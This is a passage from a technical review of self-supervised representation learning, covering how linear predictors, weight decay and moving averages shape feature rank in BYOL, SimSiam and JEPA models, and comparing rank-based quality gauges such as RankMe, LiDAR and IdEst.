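An eigenvalue can fall because the direction loses its shared signal. If the shared variance drops from 1 to 0.01 while the augmentation variance stays at 1, the ratio of shared to total variance drops from 0.5 to about 0.01.

Weight decay can also gradually eliminate a direction while the two views still agree along it, because the eigenvalue of a regularised predictor shrinks with the features. A plot of the eigenvalues looks the same whether weight decay eliminates the direction or the direction loses its shared signal, but the agreement ratio falls only in the second case.

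Neither process produces an exact zero in finite time. In the equations of Tian and colleagues, once a direction has no feature energy, the loss no longer affects the predictor's eigenvalue along it. Without weight decay, the eigenvalue then stays where it is, whatever its size. With weight decay, it shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their small-image experiments used a learning rate of 0.03, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0004. At a constant learning rate, these settings halve the eigenvalue about every 5,800 steps and reduce it from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 38,000. Some intermediate eigenvalues may therefore belong to directions that lost their feature energy long before.

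### What rescaling removes

Under squared error, an eigenvalue of 0.8 means that the predictor shrinks its input because the views disagree, and a value of 1 means no shrinkage. Rescaling always sets the largest eigenvalue to 1, which discards this information. We can then observe only how many other eigenvalues are close to 1.

Under the cosine loss, rescaling discards much less, because multiplying the whole predictor by a positive number does not change the loss. The predictor's overall size need not settle at any particular value. In Bao's equations, if $k$ surviving eigenvalues are equal, the loss terms cancel except for a remainder proportional to $1/k^2$, so almost the only effect left is weight decay, which shrinks them all together.

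A simulation by Bao is consistent with this. He trained a linear SimSiam model with 64 outputs on 512-dimensional Gaussian inputs, using a weight decay of 0.005, which is 50 times SimSiam's default. The weights shrank gradually throughout. He tracked the predictor's largest eigenvalue without rescaling and computed at each epoch the value his equations predicted it would approach. The equations had no stable positive value until about epoch 2,200, when the weights had become small enough for one to appear. The simulation gave every direction the same augmentation noise, so it does not test uneven noise.

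### What the published spectra can decide

Few published spectra come from linear predictors trained by gradient descent. One is the STL-10 spectrum of Tian and colleagues, which has a step between large and near-zero eigenvalues. Their loss scaled the outputs to length one, so the height of the step cannot be compared with an agreement ratio.

The clearest result is Liu and colleagues' ImageNet spectrum, in which most eigenvalues are near one positive constant and the rest are near zero. This is good evidence for a split and against a wide spread of agreement ratios among the surviving directions. It does not identify the cause, because the same spectrum would result from a projection or from an encoder that had become about equally insensitive to augmentation along every surviving direction.

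De Melo Costa and colleagues provide indirect evidence from JEPAs for tabular data with linear encoders. They computed a stability ratio for each mode. If the predictor is linear and symmetric, this ratio equals a fixed property of the data and the masking divided by the predictor's eigenvalue, apart from a constant. In runs with a small initial predictor and little masking, the quartiles of the ratio were 0.96, 1.76 and 3.17 at the start and 0.42, 1.63 and 7.39 at the end. The data and the masking do not change during a run, so the wider spread must come from the predictor. The change is consistent with some eigenvalues shrinking toward zero while others grow, but three quartiles are not enough to tell whether the eigenvalues form two separate groups or a smooth range.

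Spectra from closed-form predictors are harder to interpret because the formula ties the predictor's eigenvalue to the feature energy. DirectCopy sets the eigenvalue equal to the energy, DirectPred to its square root, and the NS² predictor of Richemond and colleagues approximately to its fourth root. If the cosine loss drives the eigenvalues toward the agreement ratios, the energies must take the values that produce those ratios under each formula. Without the ridge, the rescaled feature energies for the three directions in the example are as follows.

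| Predictor | Rescaled eigenvalues | Rescaled feature energies |
|---|---|---|
| DirectCopy | 1, 0.70, 0.18 | 1, 0.70, 0.18 |
| Square root | 1, 0.70, 0.18 | 1, 0.49, 0.03 |
| Fourth root | 1, 0.70, 0.18 | 1, 0.24, 0.001 |

The predictor has the same spectrum in all three rows, but the feature spectrum differs greatly. Richemond and colleagues saw more clearly separated peaks with Newton-Schulz, a square-root method, than with DirectCopy. Their histograms show feature energies, so part of the difference may come from the square-root formula, which pushes weak directions closer to zero. The formula would not explain the peak near one, because it also moves the middle direction further from one.

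Halvagal and colleagues also plotted one in ten of the feature eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. This kind of plot is good for showing which directions grow, but 0.7 and 1 are hard to tell apart on an axis that covers several powers of ten.

A nonlinear predictor has no eigenvalues, but Zhuo and colleagues measured the filter value $g$, which compares the online and target energies along each direction. For BYOL and SimSiam, the curve of $g$ had a similar shape to the curve of agreement ratios, which supports the filter account. The two curves cannot have the same height, though, because both outputs have length one, so their energies add up to the same total. If the online branch has less energy than the target along weak directions, it must have more along strong ones. With target energies of 0.9 and 0.1 and agreement ratios of 0.9 and 0.3, the measured filter would be about 1.05 and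 0.35. Zhuo and colleagues also describe the filters only as roughly increasing with energy, a description that would also fit a step from zero to one.

### A measurement that would settle it

The accounts differ most clearly in how a predictor's eigenvalue relates to the agreement ratio along the same direction. To test this, one would train a linear predictor by gradient descent under squared error, save it without rescaling at many checkpoints, and measure the agreement ratios each time. The steps at each checkpoint are:

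1. Pass two augmented views of a fixed set of images through the network, the first through the online branch and the second through the target branch, and subtract the average features.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the feature covariance matrix on half of the images.
3. On the other half, compute the agreement ratio along each eigenvector. With 10,000 images in this half, the standard error is about 0.01 or less.
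4. Compute the predictor's eigenvalue along the same vector $v$ as $v^\top Wv$, after checking that $Wv$ points almost the same way as $v$.
5. Plot the eigenvalue against the ratio, with one dot per direction.

If the filter account is right, the dots lie on the diagonal. If the projection account is right, they lie at heights of zero and one, even for directions with intermediate ratios. If the equal-variance account without noise is right, they all move toward a height of one. Weight decay puts surviving directions slightly below the diagonal and leaves others at zero even though their views agree. Repeating the run with less weight decay would test this explanation, because some of the directions left at zero should then survive.

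For a direction with an agreement ratio of 0.67, the example above gives 0.61 with weight decay and 0.67 without it, and 10,000 images are enough to detect the difference. Real training may use much weaker weight decay, which would make the two values too close to distinguish. Dead directions with a clearly positive ratio would still be visible. Several checkpoints are needed to distinguish them from slowly growing directions, which can also have eigenvalues near zero for a long time.

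The experiment is harder to run with squared error, because some networks collapse without the scaling to length one. One could use the cosine loss instead and allow the eigenvalues to differ from the ratios by a single common factor. The filter account would then predict that the eigenvalues, plotted against the ratios, fall on a straight line through the origin with an unknown slope.

The dots might also form only two clusters, one with the ratio and the eigenvalue both near zero and the other with both near one. All four accounts would then fit the eigenvalues, and the zeros and ones would come from what the encoder had learned about the augmentations.

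## What makes the rank grow, and how many directions take part

Richemond and colleagues analyze training with the linear predictor set to its optimum at every step. In a linear model, gradient descent then cannot change the relative sizes of the encoder's singular values, which rules out the rank growth they want to explain.

### An optimal predictor freezes the encoder's spectrum

In Tian and colleagues' model, $A$ is the encoder, $W$ the predictor, $\eta$ the weight decay and $E$ the correlation between the prediction error and the input. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predictor is $-EA^\top$, so the best predictor makes $EA^\top$ zero. The encoder follows $\dot A=W^\top E-\eta A$. Multiplying on the right by $A^\top$ gives

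$$\dot A A^\top=W^\top(EA^\top)-\eta AA^\top=-\eta AA^\top,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}AA^\top=-2\eta\,AA^\top .$$

The matrix $AA^\top$ is the encoder's Gram matrix, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $A$. This matrix stays constant without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so its stable rank, effective rank and participation ratio stay the same. The target cancels in the derivation, so the result holds with or without a moving average. If gradient descent updated the features directly, as in Halvagal and colleagues' equations, the same steps would show that the feature correlation matrix $C_z$ is constant.

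*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo, Richemond and colleagues, 2022) proves this result for agents that predict the features of their next state from those of the present one. The encoder stores a separate feature vector for each of a finite number of states. If the agent is equally likely to be in any state, the feature correlation matrix is the Gram matrix times a constant, so the spectrum of the features is fixed too. This helps Tang and colleagues because it prevents features that start out different from collapsing onto each other. But it also prevents the features from spreading into new directions, which is a problem for a theory of rising rank.

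The encoder can still learn by rotating its features. Tang and colleagues prove that the sum of the predictor's squared entries never falls when the transition probabilities are symmetric and the features start out orthonormal. The features turn toward directions that are easier to predict, and the predictor's eigenvalues grow while the features' energies stay the same. The conservation result therefore allows the trace of BYOL's predictor to rise, but a rise in the rank of the features needs another cause.

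Rotation can also stop too early. In a two-state example from Tang and colleagues, the agent switches state with probability 0.9 and the encoder has one output. The feature can have 4/9 of its energy in a part that is the same for both states and 5/9 in a part that changes sign between them. These parts have correlations of 1 and −0.8 with their next values, so their contributions cancel. The best predictor and its eigenvalue are then zero, and no gradient reaches the encoder, even though the feature has lost no energy.

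To test the conditions, Tang and colleagues trained two features on 100 random environments. The features stayed nearly orthogonal with a stop-gradient, an optimal predictor and small steps. They became aligned when gradients reached the target, when random noise disturbed the predictor, or when the steps were large. The effect of large steps follows from the same algebra. After a step of size $\epsilon$ without weight decay, the Gram matrix becomes

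$$AA^\top+\epsilon^2\,W^\top EE^\top W .$$

The added term passes through the predictor twice, so it mostly strengthens directions that the predictor already passes well. In Zhuo and colleagues' one-step theorem, which also relies on finite steps, weak directions gain the most. The theorem applies the step directly to the predictor's output, so it leaves out the pass back through the predictor.

### What lets the spectrum change

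A predictor that lags behind its optimum lets the features grow, but only by a limited amount. Under the balancing law of Tian and colleagues, without weight decay, the change in $AA^\top$ equals the change in $W^\top W$ divided by $\kappa$, the predictor's relative learning rate. Suppose three directions of the encoder have weight energies of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the predictor's eigenvalue rises from 0.1 to 0.8 along each of them. With $\kappa=1$, each direction's energy grows by 0.63, and the stable rank of the Gram matrix rises from 1.2 to 1.9. With $\kappa=10$, each grows by 0.063, and the stable rank rises only to 1.3. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, the growth goes to zero, which recovers the conservation result.

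This may be why a faster-learning predictor helped in Grill and colleagues' experiments while a regression-optimal one failed in Tian and colleagues'. A predictor that learns quickly protects the existing directions, but one that learns too quickly also stops new ones from growing.

The conservation result can still hold when the outputs are scaled to length one. Tang and colleagues extend their proof to any loss whose gradient with respect to the predictor is zero at the best predictor, and the cosine loss meets this condition as long as no prediction is the zero vector. The equal eigenvalues in Halvagal and colleagues' theory come from combining the cosine loss with a closed-form predictor that is not optimal for that loss.

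When the input variances are unequal, the spectrum of the features changes even though the Gram matrix stays fixed. Take three inputs with total variances of 10, 2 and 1.1 and agreement ratios of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09. One output depends on the first input, and another depends mostly on the third and slightly on the second. With an optimal predictor, the weight vector of this second output rotates toward the second input, which has a higher agreement ratio than the third, without changing length. The feature energies go from about 10 and 1.1 to 10 and 2, and their effective rank rises from 1.38 to 1.57. If the more predictable input had the smaller variance, the same rotation would lower the effective rank.

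In a deep network, the derivation still applies to the last linear layer before the predictor. That layer's weights have a constant Gram matrix, but the layers below it can change its inputs, so any growth in rank must come from those layers.

Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, analysed a nonlinear case in which the predictor starts at the identity and only its off-diagonal entries are trainable. Each of two output neurons can learn either a strong feature of the images or a weak one. Without a predictor, both tend to learn the strong feature, which is dimensional collapse. With a predictor, one neuron learns the strong feature first, and the off-diagonal entries can use that neuron to predict the other one's target. The other neuron then no longer has to learn the strong feature, which Wen and Li call the substitution effect.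 The substituted feature also speeds up the other neuron's learning of the weak feature, the acceleration effect. Both effects need a predictor that mixes its inputs, so models in which every direction evolves separately cannot reproduce them.

### Counting the directions that can escape from zero

De Melo Costa and colleagues start from an encoder whose weights are close to zero and ask how many directions can grow. Consider one input direction and one feature direction. Let $a$ be the variance of the masked input along the input direction, $c$ its covariance with the full input, and $p$ the eigenvalue of a symmetric predictor along the feature direction. If the target features are not masked, the online weight $w$ and the target weight $w_{\mathrm t}$ follow

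$$\dot w=cp\,w_{\mathrm t}-ap^2\,w,\qquad \dot w_{\mathrm t}=\beta\,(w-w_{\mathrm t}),$$

where $\beta$ is the speed of the moving average. De Melo Costa and colleagues call $cp$ the drive and $ap^2$ the decay. Their stability ratio is

$$\mu=\frac{cp}{ap^2}=\frac{c}{a}\cdot\frac1p .$$

The weights grow exponentially from any small nonzero start if $\mu>1$ and shrink back to zero if $\mu<1$. As before, $\mu>1$ exactly when the predictor's eigenvalue is below its regression value, $c/a$.

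Each pair of an input direction and a feature direction has its own ratio $\mu$. The growing part of the encoder is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each pair with $\mu>1$, so its rank cannot exceed the number of distinct input directions or the number of distinct feature directions in those pairs. De Melo Costa and colleagues call the smaller of these numbers the rank budget. One example has regression values of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09 and a predictor with eigenvalues 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, which we then multiply by two and by four.

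| Predictor multiplied by | Pairs with $\mu>1$ | Input directions | Feature directions | Rank budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The budget is an upper limit. If the predictor stayed fixed, the fastest-growing pair would eventually dominate and the effective rank would fall toward one. But during training, the predictor adapts as the features grow, and growth along a direction slows when the predictor approaches its regression value.

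The analysis holds the predictor fixed, whereas real training changes both networks at once, but this matters little while the encoder's weights are close to zero. The predictor's gradient is proportional to the square of those weights, so by the time they have grown to a small size $\delta$, the predictor has moved only by an amount of order $\delta^2$. In simulations with a trained predictor, the starting ratio correctly predicted escape or collapse in 104 of 104 runs at equal learning rates. With a predictor learning rate ten times higher, it was right in 102 of 104, and the two errors were very close to the boundary. The small gradient also removes much of the difficulty with the optimal predictor, because the predictor learns slowly where the features are weak and so lags there without any special design.

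De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the budget on three tabular datasets, with a linear encoder of 64 outputs. On each dataset, they ran every combination of nine predictor scales from 0.0001 to 10, ten masking levels and three seeds, and 804 of the 810 runs finished. The table gives the rank correlation between the effective rank of the features after 40 epochs and each of two predictions. A rank correlation of one means that the runs fall in the same order by both quantities.

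| Dataset | Rank budget | Largest single ratio |
|---|---|---|
| helena | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| aloi | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| jannis | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The budget predicts the order of the runs better than the largest ratio does, so it helps to count the directions as well as check whether any can grow. The correlations partly reflect the very wide range of predictor scales, since any quantity that falls as the scale rises would have correlated with the effective rank. They also don't show whether a budget of 20 gives an effective rank near 20. For jannis, the largest eigenvalues of the input covariance are nearly equal. De Melo Costa and colleagues suggest that in this case directions mix easily and the ratios of individual pairs become unreliable.

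The boundary at one is less accurate for nonlinear networks. In one group of runs with T-JEPA, a transformer for tabular data, three quarters of the ratios were below 0.55 at the start. Yet the effective rank rose from 7.7 to 17.1, and the network learned useful features.

### The predictor's starting size has a lower limit too

Multiplying the predictor by a constant divides every ratio by the same constant, so De Melo Costa and colleagues advise starting with a small predictor. Tian and colleagues' threshold implies the opposite, because directions with a small predictor eigenvalue die under weight decay. De Melo Costa and colleagues' own treatment of weight decay reconciles the two. Weight decay adds $\eta$ to the decay term, so a direction grows only if

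$$cp>ap^2+\eta .$$

With $c=1$, $a=1.25$ and $\eta=0.05$, this gives the same window as before, from 0.054 to 0.746.

| Predictor eigenvalue | Ratio $\mu$ without weight decay | Drive | Decay plus $\eta$ | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.7 | 0.030 | 0.051 | −0.021 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.700 | 0.663 | 0.038 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.850 | −0.050 |

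A smaller predictor always has a higher ratio, but growth is fastest at half the regression value. Below that, the gradient reaching the encoder weakens until weight decay is stronger. The tabular runs used a weight decay of only 0.00001, which in this example would put the lower limit near 0.00001. That is below the smallest scale De Melo Costa and colleagues tried, so their sweep probably could not show the harm of starting too small.

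The encoder must not start too small either, because weight decay also shrinks the predictor. While the features are close to zero, the loss hardly affects the predictor, and an eigenvalue of 0.4 falls to the lower limit of 0.054 after about 40 units of time. Meanwhile, the encoder's weight along that direction can grow about nineteenfold. If the features are still too weak by then to stop the predictor from shrinking, the direction collapses even though it started under the best conditions.

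### Starting the predictor near the identity

ResidualPred, the identity-biased predictor of De Melo Costa and colleagues, seems to conflict with the advice to start small. The two recommendations agree if masking makes the regression values larger than one. In BYOL the agreement ratio never exceeds one, so a predictor that starts at the identity gives the features no room to grow, which matches Richemond and colleagues' failed run. In a JEPA, the target can contain inputs that the context lacks. Suppose that every input has variance one and masking keeps a random share $q$ of them. For a direction of the inputs with variance $s$, the regression value is

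$$\frac ca=\frac{s}{1-q+qs}.$$

If masking keeps half the inputs, a direction with $s=3$ has a regression value of 1.5, because the regression uses the visible inputs to make up for hidden ones that vary with them. An identity predictor is then small enough that every direction with more variance than average can grow.

Wen and Li's predictor also starts at the identity, and they report that networks using it learn competitive representations without masking. They hold the diagonal fixed and train a nonlinear network, so their result doesn't contradict the linear condition. The contrast with the failed BYOL run is harder to explain, but may depend on whether the diagonal can change.

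ResidualPred adds a large number, initially 10, to each input part's attention score for itself, so at the start each visible part attends almost only to itself. This raised linear-probe accuracy from 64.6% to 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.8% to 40.9% on CIFAR-100.

De Melo Costa and colleagues also ran a pilot on ImageNet, training a small vision transformer for 30 epochs on 128×128-pixel images. They compared ResidualPred with I-JEPA, a JEPA for images, and with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the features toward a normal distribution, and averaged the results over five seeds.

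| Method | Effective rank | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 107.2 | 25.2 |
| I-JEPA with SIGReg | 185.6 | 29.2 |
| I-JEPA with ResidualPred | 188.5 | 31.7 |
| I-JEPA with both | 206.7 | 32.2 |

Every ResidualPred run beat every standard run. Freezing the ResidualPred predictor at its starting weights made the features collapse and removed the whole gain. Starting at the identity therefore helps only if the predictor can move away from it.

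De Melo Costa and colleagues limit how far they take this as support for the theory. Their proof covers only the escape from zero in linear networks and relies on shared eigenvectors. They extend the identity bias to attention by analogy. On images, the stability ratio at the start of training did not separate the two predictors, but the drive became larger for ResidualPred in all nine comparisons after a few steps that trained only the predictor. They claim that the starting budget predicts the effective rank only for tabular data. Accuracy on ImageNet is far below that of a full training run, and the advantage narrowed when they trained for 90 epochs instead of 30.

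### Which directions grow first

A budget of 20 directions doesn't determine whether they appear together or one after another. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved this problem for a linear encoder and a simplified Barlow Twins loss, which has no predictor. The loss pushes the correlation matrix between the features of two views toward the identity. If $\gamma_j$ is the shared variance of the inputs along direction $j$ and $s_j$ is the encoder's small starting weight along it, the direction stays near zero until about

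$$t_j=\frac{-\ln(s_j^2\gamma_j)}{8\gamma_j}$$

and then quickly grows to full size. With starting weights of 0.001, directions with shared variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 appear at times 1.7, 3.6 and 20. Each one lowers the loss by one unit and raises the rank by one.

Simon and colleagues saw the same steps in ResNet-50 networks trained on STL-10 with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, when the weights started small. With ordinary starting weights, the steps were less distinct, and several directions could grow at once. Most eigenvalues were still either near zero or fully grown, and directions moved from the first group to the second during training. None of these three methods uses a predictor, so two peaks in a histogram of feature energies, like those in Richemond and colleagues' closed-form runs, are not evidence that the predictor acts as a projection.

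BYOL may behave differently. Simon and colleagues note that they did not immediately see steps with it, while Halvagal and colleagues saw eigenvalues join the large ones in steps. The equations give a reason why the timing could vary more. In the Barlow Twins model, making the starting weights ten times smaller delays a direction with $\gamma_j=1$ by only 0.6 units of time, so the order depends mostly on the data. In Halvagal and colleagues' equations, the same change makes growth take almost ten times as long, so the starting weights can matter as much as the data.

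Predicting features also changes which data directions a model learns first. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) found in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* that deep linear JEPAs are biased toward features with high regression coefficients, while models that reconstruct the raw input lack this bias. The regression coefficient is how much the target changes per unit change in the context, and it equals the agreement ratio when the two views are made in the same way.

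In a small example, two directions have the same shared variance of 1 but augmentation variances of 0.11 and 1.22, so their agreement ratios are 0.90 and 0.45. In the Barlow Twins model, both appear at the same time. In a JEPA with two linear encoder layers and a linear predictor, trained with stop-gradient but no moving average and with every weight starting at 0.1, the clean direction's weights reach half their final size after 395 units of time and the noisy direction's after 434. If the network predicts the raw input instead, the times are 8.1 for the clean direction and 7.6 for the noisy one. The JEPA's target features are small at first, which slows learning and gives the difference in agreement more time to separate the two directions.

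### What the moving average does

De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that the moving average only sets a timescale. Its speed $\beta$ doesn't appear in the stability ratio, and in the linear equations the moving average slows both growth and collapse. In the example with $c=1$ and $a=1.25$, without weight decay, the weights grow or shrink at the following rates.

| Speed of the moving average | Predictor eigenvalue 0.4 ($\mu=2$) | Predictor eigenvalue 1 ($\mu=0.8$) |
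|---|---|---|
| Target equals online weights | 0.200 | −0.250 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.148 | −0.117 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.009 | −0.002 |

In Tian and colleagues' curriculum, a low target scale $\tau$ can also make a direction collapse when it would otherwise grow, but only if $\tau$ stays low. In De Melo Costa and colleagues' equations, the target weight of a direction growing at rate $\lambda$ is $\beta/(\beta+\lambda)$ times its online weight. When growth slows, the target catches up and $\tau$ returns to one, so the target's lag alone cannot stop the growth.

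The moving average can stop growth indirectly if weight decay is shrinking the predictor at the same time. In the example where the encoder could grow nineteenfold before the predictor became too small, a moving average with $\beta=0.01$ limits growth to about 1.3-fold, so its timescale can determine which directions survive.

The speed $\beta$ of the moving average also affects whether the weights escape from zero if the predictor rotates the features, which makes the drive a complex number. With a decay of 1 and a drive of $0.9\pm i$, the weights escape only for $\beta$ between about 0.13 and 7.9. De Melo Costa and colleagues' claim that the moving average cannot affect whether the weights escape applies only when the drive is real.

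Richemond and colleagues argue that the moving average keeps the retained directions orthonormal, which conflicts with the conservation result. With an optimal linear predictor, the Gram matrix of the weights stays constant, so directions that start orthonormal remain orthonormal regardless of the target. When Tang and colleagues varied the speed of the moving average in this setting, training behaved much as it did without one, except that freezing the target completely made learning weaker and less steady.

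SimSiam shows that a network can avoid collapse without a moving average, but a moving average can still affect training. Ponce and colleagues' V-JEPA run levelled off with a moving average and declined without one. A theory of the escape from zero explains little about such late changes. The moving average could also have slowed the dynamics enough to postpone the decline beyond the end of the run.

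Tian and colleagues' comparison on STL-10 best separates these claims so far. Removing the moving average hurt a predictor forced to be symmetric far more than an unconstrained one. This result already counted against the orthonormalisation account, and the pure timescale account doesn't obviously explain it either. The curriculum account explains it because a lower $\tau$ keeps slightly misaligned eigenvectors from drifting further apart during fast growth.

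A sweep over $\beta$ would be a sharper test. Each run would train a linear predictor from the same starting weights until its spectrum settles, and the sweep would be repeated without weight decay. If the moving average only sets a timescale, the number of surviving directions should be the same at every $\beta$ without weight decay, but should fall with weight decay when the average is slow. If the moving average orthonormalises the features, slower averages should make the surviving energies more equal with or without weight decay.

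## Whether a higher rank means a better representation

A rise in rank means that the energy of the features has spread over more directions, but those directions may not help with a later task, such as recognising objects. Many researchers still use rank to judge self-supervised models, because the loss is a poor guide to their quality and a linear probe needs labels and extra training.

### The case for rank as a gauge

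Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for this purpose, reasoning from the limits of a linear probe. A probe multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class, so the rank of its output exceeds the rank of the features by at most one. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest squared error with which a matrix of limited rank can approximate another matrix. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and each label is a list of 999 zeros and a single 1. If the features have rank 99, the probe's output has rank at most 100, so by the theorem its squared error is at least 90% of the sum of the squared label values.

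They also use Cover's theorem, which gives the chance that a flat boundary can separate two classes when the points are labelled at random. For 20 points and boundaries through the origin, this chance is about 1% in 5 dimensions, 50% in 10 and 99% in 15. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with the rank of the features and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

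This argument is loose because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Two dimensions are enough to separate 1,000 classes perfectly if each class forms a tight cluster at its own place on a circle, although the clusters would have to be less than 0.36 degrees wide, so a little noise would make them overlap. The theorems also concern exact rank, which is nearly always full in a trained network. A probe can give a weak direction a large weight, so a low effective rank limits the probe only if noise, regularisation or short training interferes.

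The evidence for RankMe is therefore mostly empirical. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet for 100 epochs with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO, and tested them on 11 datasets. Within each method, models with a higher RankMe usually had higher linear-probe accuracy, although a high rank did not guarantee it. A nonlinear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier gave similar curves. The rank on ImageNet also had a correlation above 0.99 with the rank on the other datasets.

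To choose a setting such as the learning rate, they train one model per value and keep the one with the highest RankMe or, if several tie, the one at which the plateau begins. Over nine such searches, the chosen models' ImageNet accuracy, measured on the projector outputs, was on average about 0.3 points below the best available, and 1.3 points below in the worst case. With α-ReQ, the gauge based on a power-law fit, the worst choice was 23.5 points below.

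Two features of the design make these results better than a user should expect elsewhere. Many of the settings Garrido and colleagues varied, such as the softmax temperature and the loss weights, directly change the rank. All their models had the same architecture, and they advise against comparing different methods by rank.

### Discounting the variation within groups of views

A linear layer at the end of a network can give the features almost any spectrum without adding information, and even a random network can have a high effective rank. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, therefore count only the variation that helps to tell images apart. Their gauge borrows from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that looks for directions separating labelled groups. Each image serves as its own group, so it needs no labels. The steps are:

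1. Take $n$ images and make $q$ views of each, in the same way as during training.
2. Compute the features $e$ of every view, the average $\mu_x$ for each image $x$, and the overall average $\mu$.
3. Compute the covariance between groups, $\Sigma_b=\mathbb{E}\,(\mu_x-\mu)(\mu_x-\mu)^\top$.
4. Compute the covariance within groups, $\Sigma_w=\mathbb{E}\,(e-\mu_x)(e-\mu_x)^\top+\delta I$, where the small constant $\delta$ makes the matrix safe to invert.
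5. Combine them into $\Sigma=\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$.
6. Take the effective rank of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$.

In the terms of the linear predictor, $\Sigma_b$ contains the shared variance $s$ and $\Sigma_w$ the augmentation variance $a$. If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors and $\delta$ is negligible, each eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is

$$\frac{s}{a}=\frac{r}{1-r},$$

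where $r$ is the agreement ratio. LiDAR thus depends on the same quantities as the best linear predictor.

Suppose ten feature directions each have a total variance of 1.25. In five of them, the shared variance is 1 and the augmentation variance is 0.25. In the other five, all the variance comes from augmentation. RankMe on the augmented views is 10, because all ten directions have the same variance. LiDAR is 5, because its eigenvalues are 4 for the first five directions and 0 for the rest. An invertible linear layer on top of the features can change RankMe, but it doesn't change LiDAR when $\delta$ is negligible.

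LiDAR has a different weakness, which is that its entropy is higher when the eigenvalues are more even. If the encoder reduces the augmentation variance of one of the five useful directions from 0.25 to 0.01, that direction's eigenvalue rises from 4 to 100 and LiDAR falls from 5 to 1.8, even though the features are now better for telling images apart.

Thilak and colleagues compared both gauges with ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, using Kendall's τ. It is 1 if the gauge and the accuracy put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. A value of 0.82 means that the gauge orders about 91% of the pairs correctly.

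| Models compared | RankMe | RankMe on augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied on a grid | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, 20 random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, epoch 100 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The first three rows use the online branch for LiDAR. data2vec is another method that predicts the features of masked inputs. LiDAR is ahead in every row except the one with random settings, where it only matches ordinary RankMe. Computing RankMe on augmented images closes part of the gap. The difference can be large when selecting a single model. Among the data2vec models, the one with the highest RankMe had 48.7% accuracy and the one with the highest LiDAR had 59.4%, while the best model had 60.4%.

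RankMe also tracked accuracy poorly within single I-JEPA training runs. It rose early and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the highest rank. LiDAR started lower, climbed steadily and followed accuracy more closely. For VICReg, however, LiDAR's good results depended on using the backbone features. On the high-dimensional projector outputs, it sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy. LiDAR scores from different methods are also hard to compare, because the groups depend on how each method makes its views.

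### Curved features and intrinsic dimension

Both measures capture spread along straight directions, but features can lie on a curved surface. For example, a single number, the distance along the curve, locates any point on a helix, even though the helix extends in three directions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point this way.

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, estimate intrinsic dimension from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines between points that connects them all. On a curve, adding points hardly lengthens the tree. On a surface, its length grows like the square root of the number of points $n$, and in $d$ dimensions like $n^{(d-1)/d}$. IdEst computes the tree for samples of increasing size, plots the logarithm of its length against $\log n$, and converts the slope $m$ into a dimension, $d=1/(1-m)$.

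A lower intrinsic dimension $d$ should help because, by an existing estimate, the test error of a well-trained classifier scales as $N^{-1/d}$ with the number of training examples $N$. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, this factor is 0.25 if $d=10$ and 0.50 if $d=20$. The estimate assumes that the classifier fits the training data, so it is not evidence that a collapsed network, whose intrinsic dimension is zero, would classify well.

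Mordacq and colleagues compared 33 pretrained models, ranging from VICReg and DINO to image–text models. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.74 for IdEst, which estimates intrinsic dimension, and 0.49 for RankMe, which estimates effective rank. As accuracy improved during DINO training, IdEst fell and RankMe rose. Both can happen at once because a surface with few intrinsic dimensions can curve through a growing number of linear dimensions. They interpret this pattern as compression of the input onto a compact surface that is spread out enough to avoid collapse.

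The comparison puts RankMe at a disadvantage because the 33 models have feature vectors of different lengths, and a longer vector allows a higher rank. When Mordacq and colleagues used the gauges to choose among settings of a single method, the results were much closer.

| Method | Range of ImageNet accuracy | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR | Chosen by IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
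| DINO, small transformer | 48.4–69.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| I-JEPA, base transformer | 49.0–66.5 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

The chosen models average 65.5% with RankMe, 65.3% with LiDAR and 66.3% with IdEst across the four rows. RankMe is best for VICReg, whose loss explicitly rewards decorrelated features, and worst for I-JEPA.

### A comparison across 260 models

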